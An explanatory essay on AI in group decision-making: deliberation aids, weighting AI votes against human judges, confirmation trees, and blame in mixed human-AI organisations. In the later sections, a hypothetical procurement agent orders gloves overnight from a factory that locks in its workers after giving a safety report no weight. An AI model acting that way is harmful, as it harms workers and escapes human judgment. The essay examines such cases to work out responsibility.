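Even a good discussion can leave some people disappointed. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI can strengthen this consent by conveying the experiences behind other people's views.

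In the system's first part, an AI interviewer talks with participants for about 45 minutes about their lives, work and opinions on policy. A language model then picks out relevant experiences and predicts how strongly each person would support a proposal. The second part is a map that shows every interviewee as an avatar, placed according to predicted support. Users click on an avatar to read excerpts and hear the person's own voice, and must look at three people with low, medium and high support before they see the decision.

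The researchers tested the two parts on 181 people in the United States. Some did the interview, some saw the map, some did both and some did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. They then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote.

The map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, which are sizeable effects for survey measures. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People who did the interview felt more heard, but the map raised their trust less, perhaps because they had invested more in the process and were more resentful when they lost. Participants' support for the policies did not measurably change, and they were no more willing to engage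 with one another.

In the panel's case, a map of this kind might let residents who opposed a clinic hear from patients who now travel two hours for treatment. The residents might still oppose the clinic but believe that the panel had reasons for its decision. It is less clear that the improvement would be due to AI. People who did not see the map were told little more than the result and that the majority had prevailed, so a page of written reasons might have helped too.

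More troublingly, the researchers made each participant lose by fixing the decision in advance and choosing profiles for the map so that average support matched it. People therefore came to trust an outcome that no real vote had produced. A public body could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had made unfairly, so greater trust is good only if the procedure is trustworthy.

### Framing, omissions and opacity

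The most familiar worry about a facilitator is that whoever drafts the statement influences what the group discusses. If the system's draft begins "The clinic may open once the owner has repaired the roof", the members are likely to argue about the roof, and those who think the staff are incompetent have to reopen a question the draft treats as settled. The Habermas Machine gives members some protection by letting them criticise and rank statements, but they never see most of the drafts, and the second model may have discarded one they would have liked better.

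That model may also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English. The essay suggests counting methods that allow for uncertain predictions, but concedes that these cannot fully correct a biased model. A small committee can avoid predictions altogether. Five people can each read and rank four drafts, and any of them can add a fifth. The simulated election is more useful for groups too large to do this.

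A human secretary also frames the discussion and may have a stake in the result, but the members know who the secretary is and can ask what was left out. For a comparable check on an AI drafter, members need to see their original opinions next to the draft and have the power to discard it.

Summaries can also drop positions, though the Habermas Machine has a fairly good record on this. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after a round of criticism tended to give the minority more than its share. But these are averages, and an individual member's point can still disappear. A summary can also water down a position, so that "E believes the head nurse is not competent" becomes "some members raised questions about staffing". The clinic's owner might need the first sentence for an appeal. Asking each member to confirm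 their own position, and printing dissents in the members' own words, would prevent much of this.

Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, argues that bringing generative AI into democratic decision-making puts an opaque process inside a public one. A democratic procedure should let people check that decisions follow the stated rules, discuss ideas in public and respond when decisions fail. But companies keep their models' training data secret, so outsiders can't verify what shaped the output, and a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide to it. Parent would keep generative AI out of the decision and have people reason through a shared, structured record of claims that anyone can inspect. AI would help them contribute to the record and would check it for coherence.

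The Habermas Machine's developers accept that opacity can undermine legitimacy. They reply that part of the system is open to inspection, because the rule that combines the rankings is explicit, and a group can choose a different rule to give minorities more weight. A draft is also easier to check than a score, since members can compare it with what they wrote. This reply works well for a panel of five who have read one another's opinions, but it is much weaker for a consultation of 50,000 people, where nobody can read all the contributions and the public has to take the summary on trust.

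*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote to the AI mediator, not to one another. A panel that worked only this way might agree on a text without its members learning to deal with one another, which matters if they have to work together for years. The panel could avoid this by using the AI's draft to start its meeting rather than to replace it.

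### Why simulated discussion cannot stand in for the real one

If a model can predict how members will rank a statement, a busy secretary may be tempted to give five AI agents the members' preliminary views, let them debate overnight, and present their agreed result in the morning.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested how well simulated groups of language-model agents match real groups. The human groups had worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people see several cards and choose which ones they must turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choice is every visible vowel and every visible odd number. Shao took 100 groups from a public collection of these discussions and created one agent for each participant.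 Each agent started from the answer that participant gave before the discussion.

The agents agreed far more often than the people. In the 45 groups where every human spoke, 51% of the human groups reached full consensus, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the model ran in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but it is fairer than the planned one. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always spoke. The planned comparison counted silent people's old answers as disagreement, which made the gap look bigger.

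Consensus among the agents was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words, to stop the model from relying on the famous answer, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still reached full agreement, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In another test, which used the original puzzle, the agents could not see one another's messages. Consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, and consensus on a wrong answer fell from 32% to 5%. Much of the chat-mode agreement therefore seems to have come from agents following one another.

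The secretary can't correct for this by assuming that real members would agree somewhat less. In an exploratory test with only 20 students, Shao replayed five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, and the agents changed their opinions less than the students had. So small a test proves little, but it suggests that the error can run in either direction depending on the question. The main results also come from one puzzle and mostly from one model, although a second model showed the same excess agreement on that puzzle.

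The Habermas Machine also relies on predictions about members, but it uses them to choose which drafts to show, and members can reject those drafts. In the overnight debate, nobody would ask C whether the argument that persuaded her agent had also persuaded her.

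## The case for counting AI judgments alongside human ones

An AI adviser can change a decision only by changing a member's mind. If the licensing panel's system correctly finds that a clinic's roof is weak and all five members dismiss the finding, the clinic opens. To avoid this, some researchers would have people and the system judge each case separately and use a fixed rule to combine the results. The system's verdict is then a counted AI judgment, which affects the result even if no member finds it convincing.

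The argument for counting AI judgments alongside human ones is about accuracy, so it applies to questions that have a right answer whatever the members want, such as whether a roof will carry a metre of snow. It doesn't apply to how much the town should value a second clinic, because that depends on what the members want.

Judging separately matters because people's mistakes partly cancel out when a group combines their judgments, as long as the members have not influenced one another. Reviewing research on group judgment in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) report that once people see one another's answers, their opinions converge, the group's error rises and they become overconfident. An AI recommendation that every member reads before voting could have a similar effect.

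### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list its assumptions:

- The voters judge independently of one another.
- Every voter has the same probability, p, of being right.
- The group decides by simple majority.
- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
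- Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.

If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches one. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches zero. The theorem considers odd-sized groups to avoid ties.

If each member of a five-person panel is right about buildings 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With 101 equally accurate members, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A panel needs far fewer members if each is more accurate. Grofman and colleagues note that with 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

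Real committees rarely meet these conditions. Members who have read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake, so extra votes add less than the theorem implies. Members also differ in skill, but under the theorem each gets one vote. Later work dropped the assumption of equal skill, which makes it possible to calculate how much weight an AI system's verdict should get.

### The best weight for each judge

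Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it, such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel who together manage a firm. If they judge independently and both options are equally likely at the outset, the rule with the best chance of being right is a weighted vote. A judge who is right with probability p gets the weight

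log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right, which are 1.5 for a judge who is right 60% of the time and 4 for one who is right 80%. Each independent verdict multiplies the odds in favour of an option by the odds of the judge who supports it. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the group can add the weights on each side. A judge who is right half the time has odds of 1 and a weight of zero.

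Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the two best members decides alone, but only 87.7% of the time if all five have equal votes. With suitable weights it reaches 92.7%, because the two best members decide when they agree and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

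Suppose the panel adds an AI system that is right about buildings 80% of the time, while each member is still right 60% of the time. The system's weight is log 4 and each member's is log 1.5, so its verdict counts as much as those of 3.4 members. With one member on its side, it outweighs the other four, so it prevails unless all five oppose it. Shapley and Grofman point out that different sets of weights can give the same outcome in every case. Here, if each member has one vote, any weight between three and five votes would give the same outcomes, so the panel's rules could give the system four.

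A system that is right more than about 88% of the time outweighs all five members together. When all five agree, their combined odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the system's odds are higher than that. In the game-theory terms that Shapley and Grofman use, the system is "dictatorial" and each member is a "dummy", a voter who can't affect any outcome. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, a 1984 article that summarises and generalises such results, calls the corresponding arrangement among human advisers the "elitist expert rule".

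The formula assumes that a group knows how often each judge is right, an assumption that Berend and Sapir call "very restrictive and often far from being fulfilled" in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Small errors in these estimates can change whose votes decide the outcome. An AI system that is right 90% of the time outweighs five members who are each right 60% of the time, but not five who are each right 61% of the time. The panel would need more than 9,000 cases with known answers to measure one member's accuracy to within a percentage point. It may never learn whether it was right to refuse a clinic, because a refused clinic doesn't open.

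Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate judges' competence when the correct answers are not known. If judges err independently, those who agree with the majority more often also tend to be right more often. The method would mislead a panel whose AI system had learned from the panel's own past decisions, because the system would reproduce the members' mistakes and its high rate of agreement would make it look more accurate than it was.

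Average accuracy also hides differences between cases. Dietrich shows in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that a similar result holds when people contribute degrees of belief instead of votes. Suppose the system gives a 95% probability that one building is safe and a 55% probability for another. If its probabilities are reliable and the other assumptions hold, the first verdict is worth about seven members' votes and the second about half of one. The group therefore needs evidence that buildings rated 95% likely to be safe are safe about 95% of the time.

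### Whether the members still decide

If a panel's AI system outweighs all five members combined, the panel could cancel its meetings without changing any result. Supporters can reply that the members chose the rule and can repeal it, much as a hospital may decide to follow a laboratory test instead of its doctors' guesses. This gives the members control over the policy, but not over individual decisions. If D can see that the system has misread the plans for a building, she cannot stop the licence, even if the other four members agree with her.

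A more practical reply is to cap the system's weight. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the case. The figures below are for five members who are each right 60% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time, all judging independently.

| Votes for the AI system | Members needed to overrule it | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 68.3% |
| One, with a coin toss for ties | Four, or three with a lucky toss | 74.0% |
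| Two | Four | 79.8% |
| Four (the most accurate rule) | Five | 80.7% |
| Six (the system decides alone) | Impossible | 80.0% |

Capping the system at two votes lowers the panel's accuracy by about one percentage point compared with the most accurate rule, and lets any four members overrule the system. The loss grows as the system improves. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same cap would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 88%.

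The table also weakens the case for the members' votes on accuracy alone. Under the best rule, the votes of five people who have read the file add less than one percentage point to the accuracy the system achieves alone. Including them is justified only if they are right more than 60% of the time, they know things the system doesn't, or there is a reason other than accuracy to include them.

A group can also let the AI vote only on factual questions where it has a good record, such as the state of the building. This only works if the panel votes on each premise, since otherwise the system has no separate question about the building to answer. Suppose the members vote 3 to 2 that the building is safe, as in the first example, but the system has two votes and finds it unsafe. The building now fails by 4 to 3, and the panel refuses the licence.

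Whether a roof is safe is only partly a factual question, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The group could decide that first, for example by requiring that the roof bear a certain load, and then count the AI system's judgment on whether it does. This would leave the value judgment to people and use the system for the factual question, where the argument for counting its judgment is strongest.

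An AI system in Kazakhstan has a seat on a board, but a panel can count a system's verdict without making it a member in that way. The panel's system could not propose a motion or question an applicant. Even so, a public body that gives such a system decisive votes could conflict with the English rule against delegating statutory powers.

### One person, one AI system and a tie-breaker

The weighted vote needs good estimates of each voter's accuracy. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler rule that doesn't need them. One person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

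The rule works like a majority vote among two people and a machine, except that the second person stays out of it when the first two votes already settle the matter. To find its accuracy, let h be the probability that each person is right and a the probability that the AI is right, and assume that all three judge independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
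- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

These add up to h² + 2h(1 − h)a. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. That is better than both the AI alone and a majority vote of three such people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree reaches 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone.

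When two people and an AI decide by majority vote, the people can overrule the AI by agreeing with each other. If each person is independently right 70% of the time, they are right in about 84% of the cases where they agree. Letting them overrule the AI therefore raises accuracy only if the AI is right less often than that. Even with a perfect AI, the group would be right only 91% of the time, because both people would be wrong in the other 9% of cases.

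In their February paper, Berger and colleagues also tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

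These accuracy figures therefore don't justify choosing the tree over full automation. Berger and colleagues argue that the tree preserves human agency and accountability, since at least one person always approves the final decision. This approval means more than signing off on an AI's recommendation, because the person reached the answer without seeing the AI's. But that person may be the only one who looks at the case. If she and the AI both reject a clinic that the other four members would have licensed, the application fails without any of the four knowing. The tree would also fail the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification, because it stops as soon as one person and the AI agree.

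The group can adjust the tree according to which mistakes it most wants to avoid. Many AI systems output a probability, and the group chooses the threshold for a yes. If the panel sets the threshold so high that the system almost never passes a building, nearly every approval will need two people. If it sets the threshold very low, one person's approval will nearly always be enough. A panel that fears collapsing roofs more than delayed openings would choose a high threshold.

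### How the tree compares with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), published two months later, compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. It uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions, examining colonoscopy videos, spotting false headlines and predicting rearrests. The researchers took answers that people had already given without AI help, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and worked out what the tree would have decided.

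The tree did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data. In four datasets the margin of uncertainty included zero, so the pooled result is more convincing than the tree's lead in all ten.

The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which make up about a third of the total. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer in those cases.

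| When they disagree and... | Tree: the second person is right | Advice: the person ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| the AI is right (21% of all cases) | 71% | 34% |
| the AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 47% | 80% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their first answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two out of three correct recommendations that contradicted it. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend and sided with a correct AI about twice as often. But that person was much worse at stopping the AI's mistakes, partly because cases that mislead an AI can mislead people too.

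On these averages, out of every 100 cases the tree gets about eight right that an advised person would get wrong, and about four wrong that an advised person would get right. The tree does better because the AI was right 77% of the time. But this advantage disappears if following a wrong verdict does a little under twice as much harm as ignoring a right one. That is a realistic possibility for a panel whose AI sometimes passes a dangerous building.

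The tree also used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the advice arrangement used only one, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person. A fairer comparison would have used two people who both received advice, with the second consulted only in hard cases.

Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best judges for tie-breaking, since they are expensive and the tree uses them only for disputed cases. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse when the tie-breaker also came from the least accurate third. On the panel, a structural engineer would be a better second judge of a roof than whichever member was free.

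Explaining the AI's advice narrowed the gap in some cases but seldom closed it. The tree was more accurate than 11 of the 16 versions of explained advice, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those last three all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A tie-breaker who is nearly guessing wastes much of the AI's accuracy, and people did better on this task when they saw the AI's answer and could follow it.

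All these results come from recombined answers, and a live tie-breaker might behave differently. In the data, the second person didn't know that anyone had disagreed. In a real office, D would know that the panel's secretary sends her only disputed files, and she might try to guess which answer came from the machine. The secretary should therefore withhold both answers, and could mix in some undisputed files so that D can't tell which are disputed.

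### Combining doctors' and language models' diagnoses

The jury theorem and the tree deal with yes-or-no questions, but many professional judgments have a long list of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined separate medical diagnoses from people and AI. They took 2,133 written cases, with 40,762 responses from physicians, from an online platform for doctors and gave the same cases to five large language models. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses, while physicians could give one diagnosis or a ranked list.

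Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored the weight of its source divided by its place on that source's list, and the diagnosis with the highest total ranked first. Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first. The clot gets 0.5 from the doctor and 1.5 from the model, and its total of 2 ranks it above pneumonia, which has 1. The researchers set the weights based on performance on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

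Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved every one of them. The fifth was worse than the average physician but still generally helped a little.

This happened because physicians and models tended to make different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In roughly a third of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. Two models were also more likely to share a wrong first choice than a physician and a model were.

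Open-ended questions make such differences more useful. Two judges who are both wrong about whether a building is safe must give the same wrong answer, but two diagnosticians who are both wrong may name different diseases, so neither error gains support. The panel could therefore ask each member and the AI system to list a building's most serious faults separately, before anyone votes on whether it is safe.

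Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains they found are probably larger than hospitals could expect. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, leaving out many routine ones, and a written case gives every diagnostician the same facts. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. A newer model would probably miss fewer diagnoses and leave physicians less to add. Whether physicians could still improve on it would depend on how often they caught its remaining mistakes.

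## The case for treating AI systems as members of the group

An organisation can give an AI system a lasting job, rather than a single task such as giving a panel its verdict on a roof. A system might order a hospital's supplies all year, bargain with suppliers and commit the hospital to contracts that no employee has read. Some philosophers think a system in such a job can belong to the group agent, much as an employee does, which would make the organisation a mixed group.

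Philosophers have only begun to study whether AI systems can be members of group agents. In its call for a workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford asked whether they could and, if so, how their presence would affect a group's obligations and responsibility. The definition of an agent doesn't exclude AI systems. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats them and companies as parallel cases, since both are goal-directed agents that aren't human.

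Whether the hospital's ordering system is a tool or a member of the group matters when deciding whether to blame the hospital. If the system is a tool, the hospital is still a group of people and the usual reasons for blaming groups apply, but if it is a member, some of those reasons may no longer hold.

### What separates a member from a tool

There is no agreed test, but ordinary employees have some features that suggest one:

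- A standing role: the group assigns the member continuing tasks, and others plan around them.
- Goals that serve the group's: the member adjusts what it does to reach some end that matters to the group.
- A say in the group's attitudes: what the member concludes can become what the group believes or intends, without anyone else having to adopt it first.

A spreadsheet has some of these features. A finance department may use the same one for ten years, and its total may go straight into the accounts and determine how much cash the company believes it has. But the spreadsheet has no goals. If a supplier goes bankrupt, it keeps adding up the invoices until a person changes it. Its formulas explain everything it does, so calling it a member of the group would add little.

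The chatbot that C consults at home comes closer to having goals, since it can plan how to answer a question and look for missing facts. But the panel has given it no role, and the panel's view of the staff changes only if C accepts the answer and votes accordingly. If the panel had the chatbot brief every meeting, it would have a standing role but still no say in the decision, because the members would judge each briefing for themselves.

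An AI agent that runs procurement can have all three features. Suppose a hospital company tells one to keep the wards stocked within a budget. The agent detects that surgical gloves are running low, requests bids, negotiates with two suppliers and places an order. Surgeons plan their week assuming the gloves will arrive. When the agent accepts a bid, the company has in practice promised to pay, though no employee has considered the purchase.

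A sceptic can object that the company chose the agent's goals and could change them overnight. Employers also set goals for their human buyers and can dismiss buyers, but a human buyer has aims outside her job, can refuse an order she finds disgraceful, and can complain if the company breaks its promises to her. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that members of a group share a joint commitment and can hold each other to it. Nobody owes the procurement agent anything, so by Gilbert's standard it isn't a member. An agent with the three features is therefore less than a full member, though it is a part of the organisation that does a member's work.

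An AI system can also be more than a tool without joining the group, if it becomes part of how one person thinks. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who relies on a navigation app to know the city and would be nearly lost without it. Because the app isn't autonomous, the paper treats driver and app as one extended agent rather than a collective in which a person and an AI system work together. If C came to depend on her chatbot in this way, the panel would still have five members, one of whom would be an extended agent. The procurement agent is different because it can place orders on its own, even when no employee is working.

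### Collective agency without shared consciousness

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and AI systems can form a collective agent, even though the AI isn't conscious. It sets three conditions: the human and artificial parts must work towards the same goals, each must contribute abilities that the other lacks, and they must keep adjusting to each other reliably over time. In one example, a radiologist who looks for tumours with an AI system learns what its confidence levels mean and where it tends to go wrong, while her feedback improves the system.

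Critics in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the first-person point of view, object that real collaboration needs mutual understanding. They argue that a judge can take in the weight of a defendant's remorse but an algorithm cannot. The article replies that judges also infer remorse from outward signs, relying on rules of thumb and unconscious biases, and that people can act together without sharing an experience. This reply is strong against anyone who already accepts that companies are agents, because if a company needs no consciousness of its own to be an agent, it is hard to see why all its parts must be conscious.

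Another objection is that the conditions are too broad. A scholar who checks her facts online relies on a search engine's servers, but they are not part of her mind. The article answers that a component counts only if it is inseparable from the larger system and indispensable to how that system processes information. This excludes the search engine, but it is a poor test of membership. A hospital's patient database may be both inseparable and indispensable without being a member, and pharmacists are members even though the hospital can replace any of them within a month.

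The account is more convincing about the group as a whole than about its parts. According to it, AI systems have no purposes of their own, and people keep control of the group's goals. A hospital could then be a hybrid agent even if its AI systems were not agents, just as a person is an agent although her cells are not. That would be enough to explain why a hospital with AI in every department still acts as one body.

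Treating an AI system as a member of the group also affects how the group should look for faults. Suppose a hiring committee uses a system whose training data favour certain applicants, and the members gradually stop questioning its scores. The committee may then discriminate more than any member would have alone. The article recommends redesigning how people and the system interact instead of repairing each part separately. That makes sense if the members' deference causes most of the discrimination, but if the scores are badly skewed, the committee should correct those first.

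### Why people must hold the right places

A group of humans and AI systems can be an agent without being fit for blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox begins with a scandal that involved no AI. The United Kingdom's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk, and a public inquiry found that the state had covered this up. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed, but each may deserve only a little blame, because they were under pressure or understood only part of what was happening. Storrs-Fox argues that only the group, here the British state, is fully culpable for harm on that scale.

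He then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents have taken over many of the jobs of engineers, mechanics, managers and quality inspectors. His argument that such a company might escape blame has six steps:

1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying but not guilty.
2. AI systems, at least those of today and the near future, have no such grasp.
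3. A group gets its grasp from members who have one. Boeing's staff can recognise that "we" were wrong to cut corners, and the company can respond by hiring more experienced inspectors.
4. Adding AI members doesn't remove this grasp, because the remaining people can still supply it.
5. But an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it was able to bring its moral grasp to bear on that act.
6. A mixed group is able to do so only if people play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

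Suppose the hospital's AI procurement agent orders gloves overnight from a factory that locks its workers in. The company's directors are conscientious, and all of them would have been horrified. But on this argument, the company isn't culpable for the order if none of them could have applied that judgment to it.

The second step of the argument is the most likely to become outdated. Language models can already discuss the ethics of a purchase at length, and philosophers disagree about what more a moral grasp requires. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) judges it unlikely that any AI technology meets the threshold for moral agency. If one ever did, the argument would still require members with a moral grasp, but it would no longer require people in particular places.

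Storrs-Fox left for a later post the question of which positions people must hold in a mixed group. He spoke at the Institute for Ethics in AI workshop in July 2025 on whether such a group can be blameworthy, and late that year he listed a paper on group agency and AI as under review. His argument still offers some guidance. Someone who approves each order is clearly in the right position. Someone who writes the agent's instructions can forbid purchases from factories that no independent inspector has visited, which applies her moral understanding to a whole class of orders, though not to a wrong she had no reason to foresee. A manager who reads a list of purchases every month can stop future orders from such a factory but can't prevent those already made. An ethics committee that never sees the orders has no influence on them, however wise its members are.

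A company might therefore avoid blame by keeping its people out of its worst decisions. Storrs-Fox sees this as a reason for regulators and company leaders to care about which decisions involve people. He also thinks there will often be reason to require AI agents to act only as members of groups that also include people, so that a group can be responsible for what the agents do.

Another way to close the loophole is to blame the company for letting the agent buy without supervision, since people did make that earlier decision. This works when the danger was obvious, but less well when nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. It can also miss what people object to. The factory's workers would blame the company for paying the people who locked them in, which is a different and more serious complaint than that its delegation policy was badly written.

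### Why not blame only the human members?

Storrs-Fox argues that in many groups that mix people and AI systems, the people would not form an agent by themselves. This is his reply to the simpler view that a company's human employees form the group agent and the AI systems are their equipment. He compares the people in these groups with a company's left-handed employees, who have no goals as a set and act together only as part of the whole company. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed ones would not become a group agent as a result. The mixed company might be the only group agent, and so the only one to hold responsible.

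The comparison fits organisations where AI systems do jobs in every department and each person works mostly with machines. It fits the licensing panel less well. If the panel gave an AI system a sixth seat, A to E could still meet without it and decide on a licence, as they did before. They would be a human-only group agent, and critics could blame that group for a bad decision. Storrs-Fox allows for such cases, since he claims only that many mixed groups contain no human-only group agent.

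### Disagreements about what makes a group blameworthy

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue against the idea that mixed groups of people and robots can be morally responsible. They think a robot could not be morally responsible even if it had every capacity that responsibility requires, because of how it acquired them. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. If someone secretly implanted new values in a woman overnight, she would not be responsible for acting on them in the way she would be if she had formed them over the years. Robots are engineered, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that their history rules out the autonomy that responsibility needs. They also deny that a robot could bear even part of the responsibility if it isn't a moral agent.

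Storrs-Fox can accept much of this, since he doesn't blame the AI members either. He disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about whether the whole group can be culpable. An argument based on AI systems being engineered may also rule out too much, because founders design companies too, and write their purposes into a charter that shareholders can later rewrite. If having designed goals excludes responsibility, it isn't clear that even a company staffed entirely by people could be responsible. Some philosophers do deny that robots or groups can be moral agents. But anyone who blames Boeing today needs a further reason to stop blaming it once some of its inspectors are machines.

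Attributionists disagree with Storrs-Fox. They hold that an agent deserves blame when its act expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason, whether or not it could have judged better. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy 2023) applies this view to groups using two imaginary companies. ACME poisons a river and knows that this will harm the villagers, but its decision procedure prevents it from giving up profit to protect the environment. Wonka poisons a river because it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check. ACME is no more able to respond to the moral reasons than Wonka is, but Piovarchy thinks the villagers can rightly blame ACME because it treated the harm to them as no reason to stop.

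On this view, the company with the procurement agent may be blameworthy whatever role its people had in the decision. If the agent had a report about the locked factory, and the company had set it up to consider only price and delivery, then the company treated the workers' safety as irrelevant. The fact that everyone was asleep at the time doesn't excuse it. Piovarchy adds that a stable bias in a group's procedure can increase the blame the group deserves, while very erratic decisions make the group less of an agent. An agent that ignores safety in every order would therefore reflect worse on the company than one that placed a single bizarre order.

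Piovarchy concedes that not all readers will share his intuition about ACME. The view is also difficult to extend to AI. If the procurement agent can itself judge that a worker's injury gives it no reason to act differently, an attributionist may have to blame the agent too, which few people want to do. An attributionist who denies that the agent makes such judgments has to find the objectionable judgment elsewhere. The company's instruction to buy at the lowest price is a good candidate when it caused the neglect, but not when the agent concluded on its own that it could ignore the report.

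Stephanie Collins, another philosopher of group agency, takes a position between these. She thinks complex machines can meet the same functional conditions as companies, because they can gather evidence and form judgments about what should be done. In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, she concludes that those conditions are not enough for blame, because a present-day machine cannot suffer or feel remorse. To be blameworthy, an agent must also have moral self-awareness, which she defines as the capacity for a felt awareness that it has done wrong.

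In Collins's account, a company gets this capacity from its members. The company is aware of its wrongdoing when a member feels "I have done wrong" from the company's point of view, and does so within the remit of her role, because of that role and while performing it. The "I" here is the company. Collins compares this to a lecturer who privately doesn't care about university rankings but, as a member of staff, feels the university's humiliation when its ranking drops.

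Collins and Storrs-Fox both think a mixed group needs people, but for different reasons. Storrs-Fox requires someone who could have influenced the act. Collins requires someone who can feel, in their role, that the group did wrong, even if the feeling comes afterwards. It may therefore be enough that the hospital's purchasing director can read about the factory and feel this as director. A hospital porter who felt ashamed of the order would probably not count, because purchasing is not part of his role.

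The table applies the three accounts to the glove order. None of them discusses this case, so the entries are inferences from their general claims.

| What happened | Culpable for Storrs-Fox? | Culpable for Collins? | Culpable for Piovarchy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager read the report about the factory and approved the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI agent had the report, gave it no weight and ordered before anyone could object | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
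| The same happened in a company with no human members | No | No | Probably |
| Neither the staff nor the AI agent had any reason to suspect the factory | No | No | No |

The second row is the hard case, because Collins's verdict there depends on whether an agent must be capable of remorse to deserve blame. Piovarchy objects to a similar argument on the grounds that guilt comes after the wrong, so being unable to feel guilt doesn't show that an agent did nothing blameworthy. Storrs-Fox's verdict follows from a principle many people accept for individuals, that someone isn't to blame for an act if they could not have applied their moral understanding to it. A company can have a person check doubtful orders before the agent places them, without waiting for philosophers to settle the question.

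### The AI director at Samruk-Kazyna

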